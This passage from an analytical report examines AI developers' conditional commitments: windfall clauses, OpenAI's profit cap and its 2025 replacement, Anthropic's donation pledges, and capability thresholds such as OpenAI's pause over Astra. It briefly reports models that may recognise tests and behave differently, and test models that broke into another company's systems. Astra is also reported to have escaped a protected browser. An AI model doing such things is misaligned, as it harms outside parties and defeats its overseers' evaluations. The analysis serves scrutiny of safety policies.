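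Ordinary business decisions could have the same effect as deliberate evasion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A developer that spends its income on computing as soon as it arrives can become very powerful while reporting little profit. Accounting rules can also produce a profit figure that bears little relation to the money coming in. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion, because a rise in its stock forced it to revalue notes it had issued. The company wasn't trying to avoid a donation, but under a clause based on profit before tax, it would have counted as making a huge loss.

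*England & Wales & Windfalls* advises stating the agreement's purpose at the start, requiring good faith, and expressly forbidding particular kinds of evasion. A judge could then rule against a firm that kept to the letter of the contract while defeating its purpose. These terms would help against a sham sale, but much less against a firm that genuinely wanted to buy more computers.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider using the firm's stock market value instead of its profit. Executives can't easily lower that value without angering their shareholders. But a firm could then owe money in a year when it made no profit, although it could pay in shares.

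### Who controls the giving

The clause makes the race safer only if the losers value the donations. If the winner chooses the causes, a rival may see the donations as another benefit to the winner and race just as hard to win. Control over the donations could even make the race worse, because a chief executive who owns only 2 percent of a firm has far more to gain from winning if they also direct $170 billion a year in donations.

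An independent distributor is the obvious remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving its managers legal duties to the beneficiaries, requiring at least two people to approve each payment, and perhaps letting the public elect some of the decision-makers. But they also suggest allowing firms some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign, and the more influence a firm has, the more it resembles a rich donor choosing its own causes.

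Independence also does not change who controls the technology. A distributor could receive hundreds of billions of dollars while the firm's executives alone still decided how to use the most powerful AI system in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately left the question of control open, and proposed that any shares given to the distributor be non-voting.

### A firm too powerful to be made to pay

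A firm that owes a large payment would by definition be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might outmaneuver the distributor in court, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm. They would also give the distributor access to any AI that might help the firm win the lawsuit.

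These measures would be useful against a firm that hopes to avoid a judgment but intends to obey one. They are weak against a firm that is prepared to ignore the courts, and the last of them requires the firm to hand its best system to its opponent. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that they cannot solve this problem within a contract. If the courts can't compel the firm, it will pay only if losing trust would hurt it more than paying, and a windfall may make that loss of trust easier to bear.

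Taxation has some of the same difficulty, since a government has to collect from the same powerful firm, but a government has police and regulators, which a distributor lacks. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred the clause partly because they thought a global tax on AI profits was politically infeasible, and because a national tax would mostly benefit people in the firm's home country.

### Signatories and newer proposals

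In May 2020, AABoyles asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a major AI company would sign a Windfall Clause by 2025 (*Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, 2020). None did, and no signatory has come to light since. OpenAI's former cap on its investors' profits resembled the clause, but it limited what shareholders could receive and was not a contract with an outside distributor.

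The closest recent proposal from a developer uses the company's value as its trigger. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) announced a fund that would hold 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If these rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would include five of them and could bring the fund to 15 percent.

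Anthropic's fund would receive its first shares without waiting for a windfall, and the company can't avoid the later steps by reporting a low profit. But the later steps are at the board's discretion, so even a publicly visible rise in value does not oblige the company to add anything. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so it is unlikely to sue if the company withholds money, as an independent distributor could. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf described the announcement as more an intention to do something later than an act now.

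Other 2026 proposals would give the public a share through a national fund. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay its returns directly to people. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund in June (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). In July, President Trump hinted at a public "contribution" from AI firms but gave few details, according to Chow's *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (2026).

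Developers may support a national fund for their own reasons. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A fund that bought stock early would share in the companies' losses as well as their gains, whereas a windfall clause costs the public nothing if they fail.

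## How OpenAI's profit cap was replaced, and what donation pledges secure

No developer has signed a Windfall Clause, but in 2019 OpenAI promised that all returns above a certain level would go to a nonprofit, a promise it replaced in 2025. The episode is the best real test so far of what happens to a profit-triggered promise once the profits look likely.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2019 it wanted to raise billions of dollars for computing power. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed limit, and the nonprofit owned everything above it. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower limits with later investors.

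In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million could keep the first $1 billion it earned. If the investment returned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the last $500 million. If it returned $800 million, the nonprofit would get nothing, although the investor would have made 80 times their money.

The cap was a conditional commitment, with a separate trigger for each investor. Unlike the distributor in a Windfall Clause, the nonprofit controlled the company that owed it the money, so it would hardly need to sue, but its board could change the deal on behalf of both sides. OpenAI limited this conflict of interest by allowing only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes and barring those directors from votes on matters such as payouts to investors. OpenAI also kept a broad power to amend. It said it was committed to its mission "legally and personally",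 but might "update our implementation as the world changes".

### From a cap to a shareholding

OpenAI changed the cap more than once before removing it. In 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a collection of public statements. That was good for the nonprofit, since an investor capped at nine times a $10 million investment would keep only $90 million. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. After ten years, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times. An investor who had not reached the cap by 2025, and whose returns then grew by less than 20 percent a year, would never reach it.

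In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to overhaul its structure. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) recounts that critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. According to the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, the plan would have left an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI defended its plans in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which it accused the critics of "serious misconceptions". Before sending the letter, it had already agreed, under pressure from both states, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

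OpenAI still planned to remove the cap. Altman argued that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work as well as people, but that there were now many contenders. This reason is weak on its own, because if competition made enormous returns unlikely, the cap would seldom have cost investors anything and they would have had little reason to mind it. OpenAI's need for capital is a better explanation. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* describes reports that recent investors could reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

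OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalization, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. All now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of about 17 percent a year.

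### Where the public's claim grew and where it shrank

Under the cap, the nonprofit held something like a stock option, which would be worthless if the company's value ended up below a certain level and very valuable if it ended up far above. The exact level is unknown because the total of all the caps is not public. Suppose the caps together allowed investors and employees to keep the first $1 trillion of the company's value. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive in three futures. The figures for the rising cap assume that the 20 percent rule applied to everyone for 15 years, which would raise the total to $15.4 trillion. The last column leaves out the warrant and assumes that the Foundation's 26 percent never shrinks, although new share sales would dilute it.

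| Company value | Fixed cap of $1 trillion | Rising cap, after 15 years | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | Nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $34.6 trillion | $13 trillion |

With a fixed cap, the nonprofit is better off holding shares if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. That threshold is about $20.8 trillion with the rising cap.

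The warrant makes up some of the difference at very high company values. OpenAI's description does not give the number of shares, but if the warrant covers new shares equal to a tenth of those already issued, the Foundation would have about $16 trillion in total at a company value of $50 trillion. That is less than half of what it would have received under the rising cap.

A company earning a windfall, as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, would be near the top of this range. Annual profits of $1.2 trillion, valued at 20 times earnings, imply a company worth $24 trillion. At that value, the nonprofit would have received $23 trillion under the fixed cap and $8.6 trillion under the rising one, while its 26 percent stake would be worth $6.2 trillion. The recapitalization therefore gave the public more if OpenAI does fairly well, but probably less if AI transforms the economy.

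How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. Suppose the company has a 90 percent chance of being worth $500 billion, a 9 percent chance of $5 trillion and a 1 percent chance of $50 trillion. The nonprofit's expected claim is $850 billion under the fixed cap, with more than half of that coming from the 1 percent chance. It is $346 billion under the rising cap and $364 billion under the shareholding. On these invented odds, the nonprofit made a roughly even trade if the rising cap covered everyone, but lost more than half of its claim if the fixed cap still applied.

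### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The public therefore had an official who could go to court on its behalf, which it lacks under most corporate promises.

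Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the deal for a year and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to advise on it. Her conditions were mostly about control. The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

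California's attorney general obtained similar terms in a signed agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its own special voting shares. The notice gives the state time to sue, but no veto. A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI cannot rewrite these terms by itself, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy.

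The conditions cover money in much less detail. California agreed not to object partly because OpenAI represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither state's published conditions give a value for the claim the nonprofit surrendered or set a minimum that the Foundation must give away each year.

The conditions on control also depend on whether the nonprofit's directors are willing to use their powers against a company that most of them help to run. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board, although one of them was to leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values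 on the business.

### A bad bargain or a safer one?

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was giving them up for about a quarter of the shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his estimate that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

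The timing also supports the critics. If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion in 2019, its first investors would have reached their profit cap, ignoring dilution, when the company was worth $300 billion. It was worth about $500 billion when it dropped the cap. The promise cost investors almost nothing in 2019, and OpenAI asked to exchange it just as it began to cost some of them a great deal. Renegotiation theory predicts this pattern, except that in OpenAI's case the same people largely ran both the party that owed the money and the party that agreed to accept less.

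OpenAI's main defense is that the nonprofit gets money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it would have had to wait until investors had received everything they were owed, which might have taken decades or never happened. If money for AI safety is most useful before very powerful systems exist, a smaller sum now could well be worth more than a larger one later.

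The company also argued that it needed an ordinary share structure to raise capital, and if keeping the cap had made OpenAI much less valuable, the nonprofit might have ended up with less. A 26 percent stake in a $5 trillion company is worth $1.3 trillion. Under the fixed cap in the table, the nonprofit would have received the same amount at a company value of $2.3 trillion. In this example, keeping the cap would have left the nonprofit worse off only if it had reduced OpenAI's value by more than half.

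The best argument for replacing the cap with stock may be the 2023 rule change, because it showed that OpenAI could apparently reduce the nonprofit's claim by adjusting the cap's terms, with few outsiders noticing. Doing that to a shareholder is harder, since the Foundation's stock rises and falls with everyone else's. The exchange made the public's claim safer. But OpenAI had created the cap because it expected, if it succeeded, to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and the nonprofit probably gave up the most if OpenAI does succeed on that scale.

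### What the Foundation owns and gives

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures. The Foundation started the year with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

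Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.025 percent of those assets. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. At the time of the recapitalization, it had promised $25 billion for health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* (2025). At its recent pace, the Foundation would take nearly 17 years to approve that much.

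American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which for $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so its board decides how fast to give. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI stock, and it would have to sell shares to make very large grants. It could sell some without losing control of OpenAI, because its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock. But selling would leave it with a smaller share of any later boom, as well as less need to wait for one, and its board, which also runs the company, may be reluctant to sell much.

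Orson Aguilar, a critic quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The grants so far are not enough evidence to tell. The foundation gave $41 million in the year it received its fortune, but it may have lacked the staff to give more, and it hired more people in 2026.

### The pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic never had a profit cap, but its founders and staff have promised to give away much of their own stock. Fortune (2026) reported that the seven cofounders pledged in January 2026 to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time, making the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, it was worth $112 billion.

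The cost of keeping the pledge thus grew more than fivefold in ten months, but the founders' remaining 20 percent grew as well. At the offering price, they would keep an average of about $4 billion each, slightly more than Forbes's January estimate of each founder's entire fortune. After a success, a promise to give a percentage is easier to keep than a promise to bear a large fixed cost, at least for someone who cares more about how much they have left than how much they gave up.

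The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 restates the pledge as 80 percent of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic". *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the prospectus also calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and they may give through charities, private foundations or other vehicles. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that they could give away almost all their stock and still help direct the company, because their votes come mainly from a separate share. Keeping that influence is therefore not a reason to back out of the pledge.

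About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a more formal pledge program. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer staff pledge. The table values each promise at the offering price. For the staff pledges and the match, it uses TechCrunch's estimates as Canelakes reports them.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
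|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80 percent | $112 billion | Revocable, with no legal force |
| Shares pledged by staff | About $20 billion | Final once a charity or donor-advised fund has the shares |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Set out in a written plan, and dependent on the staff pledges |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it owns |

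A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership of whatever goes into it, usually in return for a tax deduction, but can still recommend where the money goes. An employee who has moved shares into one cannot take them back, even if the stock rises tenfold or the employee leaves for a rival. This makes the commitment far firmer than the founders' pledge. But these funds have no yearly payout requirement, so the money can still take many years to reach a working charity.

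Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, but it still controls them because it owns the fund. It has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and binding governance rules could end that control. TechCrunch reported that the baseline for adding shares is the offering price, so the board could next add to the fund at about $124.50 a share.

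Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's commitment to the public will come if public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The founders' pledge will not face that test for some time. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and restrictions on some of the founders' stock could last until that November.

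## A promise triggered by capability: how thresholds are set, tested and declared

A company's profits and share price are much easier to verify than an AI model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A safety promise therefore depends on more steps than a financial one, and the company carries out most of them itself.

The developer first writes down a threshold, then tests its models, and someone judges from the results whether a model has crossed it. If one has, the company declares it and must do what it promised. In Anthropic's policy of July 2026, for example, one threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment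 is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterward, and have to approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

A promise tied to a capability threshold never takes effect if the tests miss a dangerous ability, or if the people reading the results decide that unclear evidence puts the model below the threshold. The company may also recognize that the model has crossed it only after staff have been using the model for months.

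### Tests that leave the question open

In February 2026, after two and a half years of working with thresholds, Anthropic reported that they had been "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models pass most of the tests of biological knowledge that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk. But a model that knows the right answers may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so these results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

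Small trials can also give misleading results by chance. Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons was a success rate of roughly 10 percent among people with no deep expertise. Suppose 20 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, and with a model's help each has exactly a 10 percent chance of success. There is a 12 percent chance that all 20 fail and the model looks safe. If the true rate is only 5 percent, there is a 26 percent chance that two or more succeed, putting the observed rate at or above the tripwire. A trial with several hundred volunteers would be much more precise, but it would cost more and probably take longer.

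Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. A newer difficulty is that models may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic acknowledges this as a growing possibility in its current policy.

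### The company as its own judge

If the tests don't settle the matter, the company has to decide how much doubt it will tolerate, and it is the company that pays for the safeguards. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost to society when

p > C / H

A developer that would bear only a share, s, of the harm, and that considers only its own interests, will act when

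p > C / (sH)

If safeguards cost $1 billion and the harm they would prevent came to $100 billion, to use invented figures, society would want the developer to pay for them once the probability of harm exceeded 1 percent. A developer that expected to bear only 5 percent of the harm would wait until the probability exceeded 20 percent. This could happen without anyone at the company lying, as long as they felt that a 10 percent chance was too small to justify the expense.

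A stricter duty can make this worse. If the safeguards cost $2 billion, the developer waits until the probability exceeds 40 percent. A threshold that requires very expensive safeguards may therefore protect the public less than one that requires moderate ones, because the developer is slower to declare that it has crossed the threshold. The developer also has less reason to pay for tests that might show it has.

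An outside reviewer could correct for some of this. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A reviewer is most needed when deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold, but the requirement applies only after Anthropic has decided. Anthropic reduced this problem in April 2026 by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review at any time. The company also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, so executives would struggle to hide a plainly wrong judgment from their colleagues. These checks are much weaker when the evidence can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

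### Acting before anyone is sure

A developer can promise to add safeguards once it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, or to add them unless it can rule that out. Under the first rule, it can delay safeguards by running tests that prove little. Under the second, it must add safeguards if its tests are inconclusive, which gives it a reason to develop better tests.

The second rule also handles serious but unproven risks better. Under the first rule, a model with a 30 percent chance of having crossed the threshold would probably not count as having crossed it. In the example above, leaving that model without safeguards has an expected cost to the public of $30 billion, while adding them costs $1 billion.

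The drawback is that once every new model passes the easy tests, a developer can't rule out the danger for any of them. The rule then applies to all its models, and outsiders can no longer use it to identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that acting under uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. The rule is also much easier to accept when it requires a filter on biology questions than when it requires an indefinite pause. A company facing a pause will be tempted to decide that it can rule out the danger.

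In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already tried to get around this problem by promising to report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, and it wrote such a report for Opus 4.6. Comparing two models is easier than deciding whether one can do the work of a research team, so this trigger leaves the company less room to put off the report.

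### Anthropic's biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and required level 3, or ASL-3, for a model past the biological threshold. ASL-3 meant tighter controls on what users could get from the model and better protection of its weights against theft. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as the research organization GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

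Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The main addition was a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic later described the costs to its operations as "reasonable", without giving a figure.

The promise to pause was never tested, because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic had published a plan for them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, and its staff knew that a launch might depend on finishing the work. Anthropic counts this internal pressure as one of the policy's successes. The case is good evidence that a conditional promise can lead a company to prepare in advance, which makes the promise easier to keep, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would have delayed a model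 if the preparations had failed.

Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet. On May 14, eight days before the release, it amended a footnote so that the required security no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision, but a reader who knew only that the company had met its ASL-3 standard could not tell that it had just relaxed that standard.

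The duty continued after the launch, since the classifiers have to keep working for as long as people use the model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice earlier. As a result, it raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk, though still to no higher than "low". Outsiders who believed that the safeguards were fully in place could not have found the gap themselves.

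### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI's case involved a real delay. The highest cybersecurity rating in its Preparedness Framework is "Critical". A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems. It also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

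On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Accounts differ on what OpenAI's framework required. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune (2026) described a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI wrote that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

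OpenAI had also slowed its training because of a serious security incident, disclosed in July, in which models it was testing broke into another company's systems. The training it paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
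| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI gave different explanations for the two-week pause. Its August 18 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident. But on September 1, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

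The September explanation fits the dates better. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on August 18, so if it lasted a full two weeks, it began by August 4. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of August 6. The incident therefore probably started the pause, although early test results may have added to the worry. The framework better explains the steps OpenAI announced on August 7, such as halting Astra work that fell short of the new security rules and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Either could have caused the hold on the largest run, since that run involved future versions of Astra and OpenAI wanted a safer environment for training them.

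OpenAI acted on suspicion and confirmed the rating 25 days later. The tests were much more conclusive than those in biology, because testers can prove that a model is able to break into a system by having it do so safely, but they can't safely stage the release of a biological weapon. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system.

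OpenAI had already restarted its largest run by the time it confirmed the rating. An outsider who waited for a formal declaration before checking whether OpenAI had paused would have found most of the pause over. OpenAI also decided for itself that the new safeguards were good enough to resume training and release the model. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other defenses, such as classifiers and monitoring, would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

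The public can't tell how much the pause hurt OpenAI. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference, or model use, it was monitoring. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and warned other customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. Astra came out 27 days after the August 7 announcement, so the finding can't have delayed it by more than that. Sam Altman had said on the first day that OpenAI needed "a little longer", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

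Rivals did not join the pause. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for one, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up some ground to its competitors, which makes this the most convincing of the three cases. But OpenAI had also just caused harm to an outsider and needed to show that it had its models under control, so it might have paused even if it had never written a framework.

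### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's next threshold concerned the speed of its own research. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities of every other kind could arrive faster than people can prepare for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The company clarified the wording of this second test in April 2026.

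Twice the normal rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, which a company would have to roughly match in a single year. The comparison is with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly, and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

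On August 14, 2026, Anthropic reported that its research had sped up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

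METR, which had access to the private version, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. No available measurement can distinguish these, so "less than 2" was true of the estimate but misled readers about how close it was to 2.

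Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic's conclusion in August was therefore defensible if the rule required a declaration only when the company thought it had probably crossed. If the rule required a declaration unless the company could rule out a crossing, Anthropic would have had to declare at once, instead of 88 days later.

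METR had meanwhile spent 11 weeks studying the company for a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined internal data on released and unreleased models, staffing, computing power and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

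Readers can draw different conclusions from those figures. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable when the subject is how to speed up AI research, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

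Anthropic changed its position while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's reports, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. According to a document dated the previous day, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this too.

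A company that waits for benchmarks before declaring will act late, because they show faster progress only after the research that produced it. Declaring on the basis of expectations avoids this delay, but expectations are even harder to check than test results. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it had kept METR from publishing. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration appeared in a securities filing, where a company can be sued for leaving out facts that investors need. That legal risk may have done more than the safety policy to push Anthropic toward disclosure.

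### What the declaration required of Anthropic

The policy says that at this threshold Anthropic will carry out ambitious projects to protect its models against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep complete records of its important AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI models. It will also examine Claude's behavior systematically, become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try, and publish progress reports, subject to outside review.

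Much of this work was already under way. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. On October 6, nearly three months ahead of its target, it met its goal of breaking its own safeguards, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic set these goals early enough to be useful when it reached the threshold, which is what a conditional promise should encourage, but the declaration therefore added little to what the company was already doing. In its policy, Anthropic describes its safety roadmap goals as public targets and "not hard commitments".

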